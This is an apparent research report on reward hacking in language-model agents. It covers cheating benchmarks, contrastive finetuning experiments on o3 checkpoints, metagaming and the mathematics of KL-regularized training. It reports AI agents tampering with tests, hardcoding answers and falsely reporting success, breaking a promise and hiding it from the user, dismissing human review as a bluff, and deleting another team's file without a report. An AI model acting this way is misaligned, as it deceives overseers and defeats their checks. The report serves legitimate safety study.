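On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It measures the share of runs in which each model's agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

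OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in September, deliberately gives agents chances to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph from visual clues, but the photo's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Nine agents had overall cheating rates between 11% and 78% across ten categories of task.

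Some models appear in both comparisons. For GPT-6 Astra, the table gives the range that Gray Swan (2026) reported in its launch statement for a group of models with low rates.

| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7–9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The gap for GPT-6 Astra suggests that neither number is a fixed property of the model. Cheating rates vary just as much between categories within CheatBench. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games. GPT-6 Astra cheated in all the tedious arithmetic tasks and in none of the drawing or software tasks. More than half of Opus 5.5's overall CheatBench score comes from mathematics, where 62% of the time it opened an archive containing someone else's supposed proof. Those tasks didn't grade the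 mathematics, so opening the archive couldn't have earned a better grade, though the model may not have had that information.

The software that gives a model tools and runs its commands also matters. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's software to a general-purpose alternative, its average rate rose from 42% to 97%.

In a chess test where the agent could secretly consult a chess engine, changing one sentence of the prompt changed how often GPT-6 Astra did so. It consulted the engine in 90% of 20 games when the prompt was about beating the best chess algorithms, and in 15% when the prompt was about its ability against other players.

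### What the spread says about motive

All these models come from developers who use reinforcement learning, so training on reward doesn't by itself determine how much a model cheats, though it can make cheating more common. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. The one trained mainly on example answers cheated in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained with reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Other parts of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. Both views predict a gap like this, because training on tests that a model can game should reinforce gaming, whatever the motive.

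A low cheating rate could come from a model that has learned to work honestly or from a reward-seeker that has learned that its graders punish cheating. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 might want the same thing but have had graders with very different standards. The rates can help someone choose a model, but they aren't a way to rank models by how much they want reward. Gray Swan calls reward hacking a "habit" that models often learn in training, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the tracker doesn't test it.

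Models' responses to instructions provide a little more evidence. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts, scores fell from 47% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, from 46% to 13% for Fable 5.1 and from 75% to 59% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In METR's 2025 experiment, which Rogero reproduces, adding "Please do not cheat" had no effect on the 80% cheating rate, and asking the model to use only the methods the designer intended raised it to 95%.

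Astra's large drop is hard to explain if the policy wants a high score above all, unless it took the sentence as a warning that cheating would lower its score. Obedience is a simpler explanation. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, describes current models as "extremely rabid instruction followers" in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

A policy that cared mainly about its grader's approval should also behave well when it suspects an honesty test. Yet agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the others. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command. This looks more like a habit the model failed to control than a careful attempt to please a grader. The comparison of cheating rates is flawed, however, because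 agents are most likely to suspect a test after finding the material planted to tempt them, and agents that haven't found it have less opportunity to cheat.

### Turner's predictions

Turner has made two public predictions that could show his view to be wrong. He predicts that the first of these questions will resolve no. It resolves yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

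1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses reward more than 70% of the time across diverse contexts.
2. This behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

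The second question is whether reinforcement learning alone can produce this result. It resolves yes if the first question does and at least one of three further conditions is met. Researchers could replicate the result in a model whose pretraining included no text about AI, or show that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI. A credible analysis showing that the behaviour came from the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone would also count.

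The first condition is close to the definition of a reward-maximizer, and 70% is a fairly generous threshold for "reliably". But the condition would miss a policy that pursues reward only in some settings. If a model chose reward 95% of the time in coding tasks and 20% in conversation, and the tests were split evenly between the two, its average would be 57.5%. The question would resolve no, even though the model would be a serious problem for anyone who used it to write code.

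The third condition is harder to defend. Suppose an experimenter offers a policy full marks for a blank page, and the policy accepts every time, in every kind of task. The policy meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, and he writes that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering. But the question could still resolve no, because the policy hasn't tampered with anything or deceived anyone.

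He has good reason to want such a condition. Thaman describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests no honest solution can pass. A model that hardcodes answers there chooses reward over the task, but it may do so only out of a strong coding habit, and without the third condition that might be enough to refute Turner. Phan and colleagues add that a model may think an impossible test is broken and try to repair it, so it may not see a choice between reward and the task.

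But the condition doesn't clearly exclude such cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures deceived the program that checked them. Someone could describe that as deceiving the process that assigns reward, or as just completing the task in an unintended way, and the answer to Turner's question might depend on which description they choose.

A fairer third condition would be that the policy changes its choices when it learns that something else now earns reward. This would exclude most simple habits but still include the policy that accepts full marks for a blank page. Turner could reasonably still treat tampering as a separate and more alarming question.

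A yes would be strong evidence that reward can become a policy's objective, while a no might only mean that developers had trained their models not to tamper, or that nobody had run the right experiment. The second question is important for Turner's theory, but if a policy responds to the grader, it makes little difference to the grader's designer whether the policy learned this from reinforcement learning or from stories about AI.

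### Tests that could tell the difference

One CheatBench task comes close to offering the choice in Turner's first condition. The agent has to count the roughly 1,000 pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker accepts only an eight-digit number hidden in a file. An agent that cared only about the checker's verdict would submit an eight-digit number, while one that cared about the puzzle would report about 1,000 pieces and complain about the checker.

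Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 20% of these puzzles, Kimi K3 in 80%, and the other six agents in all of them. But these rates also include agents that ran a forbidden script or cropped the image to help them count. We could learn much more about motive from how many agents submitted the absurd number, and how many of those admitted that it couldn't be right. Even then, an agent might submit it because the prompt says that an accepted count ends the task.

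Researchers could also test agents that believe nobody will score their work. A reward-seeker would then have no reason to cheat, while an agent that cheats out of habit should continue. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which found coding agents exaggerating their success and weakening checks in real sessions with users. In nearly 2% of the sessions, this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Habit explains such behaviour outside tests slightly better than reward-seeking does, although a model could regard its user as a grader or believe that it is still in training.

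Another good test would be to give the model a way to raise its score that resembles nothing in its training and requires no coding tricks. A model that hardcodes answers may have had thousands of chances to learn how, so its cheating could be a habit. A habit shouldn't lead it to use the new method the first time it appears, but a policy that pursues reward in general might. The test depends on knowing what the training contained, which outsiders usually can't check.

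Højmark and colleagues took the remaining option, which is to keep the task the same and change only what the model believes its grader wants.

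## Do models follow what they believe the grader wants?

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to put a sentence about the grader in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this, but they sometimes couldn't tell what had decided a model's answer because the sentence had prompted long reasoning about the purpose of the exercise. In rarer and clearer cases, a model concluded that someone was testing it. For example, GPT-5.5 read that a grader and the users wanted different styles of code, decided that this was a test, and wrote what the users wanted. A model that reasons this way may be trying to please whoever is really grading it, so a reward-seeking model could appear to be loyal to its users.

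The team therefore planted the belief through training. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, set in a world where some claim is true. Researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. Afterwards the model tends to treat the claim as fact, and nothing in the prompt reveals the test. The finetuning changes the weights, but no grader scores any answers, so any change in behaviour comes from learning about a grader rather than from being trained by one. The change is therefore a good stand-in for how the model would respond with its weights fixed.

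The claims were about trivial points of Python style. A programmer can build a list with a for-loop or a one-line list comprehension, and can put text in single or double quotes. A program can catch its errors and carry on, or stop at the first one. In one document, a screencast script, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise. In another, a company meeting transcript, OpenAI's leaders call double quotes a commitment. The team limited the documents to what people and graders prefer, because a model that read about other AIs changing their style might simply copy them.

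### Why one belief is not enough

A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might start writing them for reasons other than pleasing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the documents describing the grader's preference may just have made the model more likely to think of comprehensions. The model may also expect its users to have the same preference.

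The second explanation came up in early experiments on models the team had trained to please a known authority. One model, which aimed to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions. The shift in style was about the same size whichever authority the documents described, so the team couldn't use it to tell whom a model was trying to please.

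The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. For the first copy, the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and a rival authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the gap between the copies:

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 85% of its programs and the second in 25%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. One that liked comprehensions whatever anyone else thought would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

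Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, though both are increases of 9 points. For most comparisons the team therefore used the gap in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). The two increases in the example are then 0.36 and 2.4. Because the logarithm is infinite at 0% and 100%, the team added one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to every count.

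### Models with a known target

To check the method, the researchers made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. For each version, they told the model to act for one authority (the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), kept the runs in which it did so, and had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal. They then trained the version to imitate the rewritten runs.

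On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and for-loops. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, and the training did move it towards the users. But a positive gap for the grader still doesn't prove that a model has learned to please the grader, so comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable than any single gap.

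In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues finetuned a model on synthetic documents about biases in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. No training had reinforced those behaviours, so the model can't have learned each one as a separate habit. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to exploit its graders, so their result shows only that a model can act on what it reads about a grader. It doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces models that do this.

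### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues studied this question using four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

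On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that it grew was 100% to three decimal places in all three cases. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, which suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

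The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about promises. On Agentic Coding, where the model works through programming exercises with tools, the probability of a rise was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. In a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and the users probably shrank. Agentic Coding is arguably the closest of these tasks to ordinary programming work, so its weak result is a reason for caution.

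The style choices are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model can finish its work only with a restricted editing tool, but to get the permissions it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents for one copy of the model said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these two preferences.

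| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise almost as often before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept the promise 91% of the time, although its documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. That honesty would presumably disappear if the grader's preferences changed again. In a second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

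Some of the late checkpoint's reasoning made the choice explicit. In one run the researchers picked as an example, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

### Models that had learned to game tests

A model that cheats on tests may only have a habit of cheating. Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. If this were just a habit, we would have no reason to expect it to affect how the models responded to a grader's preferences about loops.

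For the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, gpt-oss-120b's average gap over the three rivals rose from 33 to 86 points, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The absolute figures for Kimi are hard to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and neither is very relevant to a model from another company.

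The documents never mentioned test files, so this is good evidence that training on tests a model can game may produce a broad tendency to satisfy graders, along with the particular tricks. The same models' habits could also be crude. When the researchers asked the gpt-oss-120b version a plain question in chat about who preferred which style, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. It instead tried to search for a code repository or a website, which the chat gave it no way to do.

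### What the planted beliefs leave open

The finetuned o3 checkpoints could report the planted facts when asked directly, but seldom mentioned them while working on a task. On ten of the 14 sets of tasks, even the longest fifth of the early checkpoint's answers mentioned the facts only about 1% of the time, compared with 11% for the late checkpoint. The gap may therefore have grown partly because the late checkpoint recalled the facts more often.

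To check, the researchers recomputed the gap using only answers that recalled a preference correctly. The gap still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each rival. But on those ten sets of tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and sometimes none.

Recall was also lopsided. On the four original sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints wrote almost entirely about the grader's preferences rather than anyone else's. An answer could pass the filter by recalling only one side's preferences correctly, so a model might have remembered that the grader likes comprehensions, forgotten that users don't, and assumed that users would agree with the grader. Such cases would bring back the original problem with planting a single belief.

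The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership could always say what EU law preferred after reading the EU documents alone, but only 27% of the time after reading both sets of documents. In many of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences in its reasoning but gave the leadership's. Poor recall can therefore be a sign of whom a model is trying to please, which partly answers the objection. That may be why o3 thought mostly about the grader, but the experiments don't establish it. The promise task is less open to the objection because, at least in the published example, the model recalled both sides before choosing.

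Other checks went reasonably well. The rise remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length and when they used percentage points instead of log-odds. They searched about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion that the facts had been planted, and found one. But a model's suspicion might not appear in its answers, and future models may be better at detecting such training.

The evidence comes from one training run, on tasks that mostly involve short programs. If the method finds no gap in another model, the model could lack reward-seeking, or the documents could have failed to work on it.

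The gap also can't distinguish terminal reward-seekers from instrumental ones, since both follow the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to examine o3's reasons more closely. The user asks for a number, and stray metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards a different kind of number from the one the user wants. The late checkpoint often followed the metadata, but not when the researchers renamed the "reward" field as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just following any hint it saw. It even decoded the hint from an obscure programming language that is hard to read.

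The late checkpoint sometimes followed the metadata even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some runs it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. One commenter thought this pointed to a model that wants reward in the current episode, because a schemer with long-term goals would avoid such an obvious trick. The researchers replied that a schemer might reasonably expect to get away with it, since developers rarely do major retraining over something so small. A model with long-term goals might also have learned to pursue the score out of habit because this worked so well in training. It is therefore hard to rule out either kind of model.

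### Signs of a grader inside the network

Researchers can also look for signs of grader awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic reports such work in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that found these signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

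Anthropic used linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to show that Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-exploit environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and that the difference grew over training. According to a summary of the model's card by the vendor Digital Applied (2026), the model had hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of episodes in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation. In 6%, the awareness was actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it advertise its own transparency, but not the code itself.

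Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can know about a grader without trying to please it. But Fable 5's representation of the grader did affect its behaviour. When Anthropic altered the model's activations to suppress that representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

That still doesn't show that the model follows its grader's wishes, because suppressing the representation could also make it worse at working out what a task requires. Finetuning on planted documents is more specific, since it can reverse what the model believes the grader wants. However, the test is then run on a finetuned copy rather than on the model itself, as it is when activations are altered.

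### Metagaming

The o3 run also changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe a growing tendency to think about how someone might score or monitor a task. They call this metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose their moves. Strictly, metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative.

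On alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred on the task about falsifying reports, where reasoning length hardly changed.

Incentives affected how much the model talked about being tested. In one version of an exercise, the model was told in the prompt that scoring above a threshold would stop the developers from deploying it. Talk of evaluation increased over training in that version, but not in one where scoring *below* the threshold would stop deployment.

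Metagaming is better evidence of what a model thinks about than of its goals. A model can metagame without seeking reward, and a reward-seeker might not metagame if the task itself describes the grader.

The effects of safety training varied widely across tests. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell from 62.1% of answers at the end of the capability run to 58.3% in the o3 that OpenAI released. On the exercise where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

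Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last result means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Training against a model's written thoughts about its grader might have either effect, so the figures from before safety training are easier to interpret.

Metagaming also depends heavily on the task. Researchers on the project saw a lot of it when o3 had to fix the bugs in a codebase, and almost none on very simple coding tasks. A comment on *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* describes a test with about 100 variants. Only one, which asked for a convincing phishing email, led to extensive reasoning about grading.

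In real use, metagaming seems to be rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down and the monitors caught.

### Graded episodes and ordinary use

In August 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that models pursue the score mainly in "graded episodes", tasks that look like a benchmark or a training exercise, with a clear end and a result that a program can check. His main example was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR found cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Sol would be close to useless if it behaved like that everywhere, but nostalgebraist used it almost every day for programming and design and could hardly remember it cheating.

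He distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward, which changes with the evidence, from fixed reflexes that reward has instilled. These reflexes are close to what this report calls learned heuristics. Claude Fable 5, for example, has verbal habits that many people find annoying. It can explain exactly why a particular user dislikes them and then use them again in the next reply. A model trying to please that user would stop, as would one trying to please a judge that could see the user was unhappy. He thinks most of the faults people notice in everyday use are reflexes.

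He also gave Claude the same task in two ways. When he gave it a numerical score to maximize, it found solutions that raised the score but missed the point of the task. When he showed it the scoring criteria only as a description of what he wanted, the solutions were much better, though perhaps slightly worse by the original score. This was his own experience, not a controlled experiment, and he presents the broader idea as a hypothesis that someone should test.

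A researcher involved in the contrastive experiments objected that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, since other users do see models cheat in everyday coding. Nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and had never claimed that all ordinary use was free of cheating. Transluce found flagrant or serious misbehaviour in nearly 2% of real coding sessions. This is compatible with both accounts, because a careful user could easily miss a problem that rare, though it would still affect many people.

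Other readers suggested that supervision might be the important difference. Someone who talks to a model every few minutes can correct it, while a model that works alone for hours has more chances to go wrong. One reader had told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later it reported success, having disabled 15 of the tests and hardcoded the answers to 10 others. This was ordinary use, but the tests and clear end point also made it look like a graded episode. The important difference might also be task difficulty, because a model may cheat only when honest work has failed.

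A simple experiment could separate these explanations. It would give a model the same programming task with and without a visible score, vary how often a person checks in, and repeat each condition with an easier version of the task. If nostalgebraist is right, removing the score should reduce cheating even when the model works alone on a difficult task.

A harder objection to answer is that good everyday behaviour may also come from pursuing reward. Developers probably train models on realistic requests too, with graders that apply long lists of criteria. When a model can't guess what such a grader will check, doing what the user wants may be its best way to score well. A model that behaved well in conversation might then be pursuing the score there as much as on a benchmark. Researchers could test this with documents that describe users and graders as having opposite preferences about conversation,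 but the experiments on o3 tested only code and tasks that involved writing it.

Nostalgebraist also criticised the concept of metagaming, because whether a model is doing it depends on what the prompt's author had in mind. If a model asked to fix a program considers what the tests will check, one person might see this as part of doing the job well and another as an unwelcome interest in the grader, even if the prompt is the same. A researcher on the project agreed that the concept was loose, but pointed to cases where the model reasoned about monitors that nothing in the task had mentioned. The contrastive gap largely avoids this problem because it measures what a model does, so no one has to decide which of its thoughts were out of place.

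MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that safety training can make a model's behaviour depend on context. After their model had learned to game coding tests and begun to misbehave more widely, they gave it standard safety training on chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks that required using tools, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem.

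Their result concerns general misbehaviour such as sabotage, rather than following a grader. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3, they found no misaligned behaviour, although the model thought about graders constantly in other settings. It had rarely succeeded in gaming its tests during that part of training, which may be why it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. So a model that avoids sabotage may still follow its grader.

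### A reward-seeker in some contexts only

Suppose a model pursues the score on coding tasks and behaves like a helpful colleague in conversation. Someone who thinks reward is its objective can say that it pursues reward whenever it believes a grader is present. But if it believes nobody is scoring a conversation, wanting a high score gives it no reason to say one thing rather than another. It would need other habits or values to be useful there, so reward couldn't be its only objective.

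Shard theory predicts this sort of division more directly, because it ties each value to situations like the ones where training reinforced it. However, the o3 results don't fit the simplest version of the rival view, in which training produces only learned heuristics. A heuristic that operates without reference to reward shouldn't change when a model reads that a grader prefers double quotes. Shard theory can account for o3 only if a shard can represent a grader and use new information about it.

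The two accounts still differ about what makes the model start pursuing the score. It could be a belief that someone is grading the work, or it could be a resemblance to past training. Usually these go together, but an experimenter could separate them:

| Situation | If belief in a grader matters | If resemblance to training matters |
|---|---|---|
| A coding benchmark that the model believes nobody will score | It stops pursuing the score | It keeps pursuing the score |
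| A casual conversation that the model believes a grader will score | It starts pursuing the score | It carries on as usual |

Synthetic documents could give a model either belief, for example by describing a company that scores casual conversations and leaves certain coding tasks ungraded. The model would have to remember this while it worked, but the o3 checkpoints were not very good at that. A mixed result is also quite possible, since a model might need both a familiar kind of task and a belief that its score counts.

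## Who is the follower, the policy or the process that trains it?

A policy made up entirely of habits doesn't act on beliefs about its grader, so telling it about a new grader can't change what it does, but training it under the new grader can. After enough updates, the policy gives more of the answers that now score well, and an outsider might think it had studied the rule and adapted to it. The training process can therefore be the follower in a strategic classification game even if the policy can't.

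### Training as a best response

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a single prompt, training then searches for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums run over every possible answer y. The first is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and the reference policy π_ref. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π shifts probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that β determines how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference.

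The follower's payoff in the original game, f(x′) − c(x, x′), has the same form, a gain minus the cost of moving. Reward corresponds to the verdict, the reference policy to the original features, and β times the divergence to the cost of buying books. Korbak and colleagues don't write about strategic classification, so this comparison is an inference.

The best policy takes only a few lines to derive. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives

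r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β = λ

where λ is the same for all answers. Rearranging gives

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers game the tests, and that those answers score 1 point higher than the rest. The odds of gaming start at 1 to 99, and the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which raises the odds to about 222 to 1, so about 99.6% of answers game the tests. At β = 1 the factor is only about 2.7, and the share rises to about 2.7%. Half the answers game the tests at β ≈ 0.22.

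At β = 0.1, going from 1% to 99.6% raises the expected reward by 0.99 and incurs a penalty of 0.46. At β = 1, the penalty for the same move would be 4.56, far more than the gain, so the best response is a small shift that raises the expected reward by 0.017 and incurs a penalty of 0.010.

The formula doesn't include the policy's motives. If half of the gamed answers came from a desire for reward and half from a coding habit, each half would grow from 0.5% to 49.8% at β = 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. So the ideal version of training responds to the grader as a rational follower would, and the policy's motives matter only if they affect the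 starting probabilities or the scores.

Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe the same formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is evidence about which answers are good. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their reading is a reason to be careful with the word "follower", because the mathematics of a best response can describe a process in which nobody wants anything.

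The optimum is also an exact best response only as a choice of probabilities over answers. Its individual answers would look a bit erratic, since it sometimes gives lower-scoring ones. Game theorists call this kind of noisy choice a quantal response, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs it with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness.

### Where real training falls short

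Real training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers can't compute it by listing every response, so the algorithm samples some responses, scores them and adjusts the weights.

The biggest gap between the optimum and the trained policy concerns answers that training never samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference policy can produce, and a high enough reward can make even a very rare output dominant. If a trick starts at one answer in a million and scores 1 point higher than the alternatives, the optimum at β = 0.05 uses it 99.8% of the time. But a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never trying the trick, in which case nothing reinforces it directly. Mallen and Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for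 predicting AI motivations* that many current models probably finish training without various kinds of gaming that would have earned reward, because they never explored them.

Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The same essay gives the example of an AI that is caught a few times trying a trick early in training and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more. Suppose honest work scores 0.8, a crude trick 0.2 and a subtle one 1. If nine in ten tricks are crude, tricks score 0.28 on average, which is less than honest work. An update that makes the policy less inclined to try tricks will suppress the subtle version along with the crude one.

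The network may not be able to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained tiny models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. For all eight randomly generated starting models, training with a KL penalty made nearly every output valid but almost eliminated variety. The trained models were further from the target distribution than other policies that the same models could have represented.

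Stopping training after a limited number of steps has much the same effect as a penalty. In the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, a strategy's share after time t is proportional to its starting share times e^(rt). This is the formula for the optimum with 1/t in place of β. Without a penalty, the 1% of gamed answers would reach 2.7% at time 1 and 99.6% at time 10. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping when the divergence reaches a threshold. So when developers of reasoning models drop the penalty, moving away from the reference still takes training time.

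Policy-gradient training favors answers the policy already samples often more than the replicator equation does, because it learns slowly from answers the policy rarely samples. For the two-answer policy from the Canberra example, with a learning rate of 0.5, average updates would raise the probability of an answer whose reward is 1 point higher from 1% to 50% in about 220 steps. Starting from 0.1%, they would need about 2,000 steps.

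The best-response formula is therefore more reliable for tricks that a model already uses occasionally than for ones it has hardly ever tried. Without a penalty or a time limit, the formula would predict an extreme response. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, even when exploration is perfect and the grader is right about which answer is best.

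### Training response and fixed-weights response

A developer whose policy hardcodes the answers to visible tests could add hidden tests to catch this. The developer could then train the policy further with the hidden tests in the grader, or leave the weights unchanged and tell the policy that the hidden tests exist.

The first option produces a training response. In the example with β = 0.1, gaming had risen to 99.6%. If gaming now scores 1 point lower than honest work, and the developer uses the trained policy as the new reference, gaming falls back to exactly 1% at the optimum. This happens whether the policy was gaming the tests out of habit or to get reward.

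The second option tests how the policy responds while its weights are fixed. A policy that hardcodes out of habit will keep doing it, but a reward-seeker or a reward-maximizer will stop if it expects hardcoding to reduce its reward, though it may look for another way to pass. Gwern's two lever-pulling networks differed in the same way, since only the one that received its past rewards could adapt with its weights frozen.

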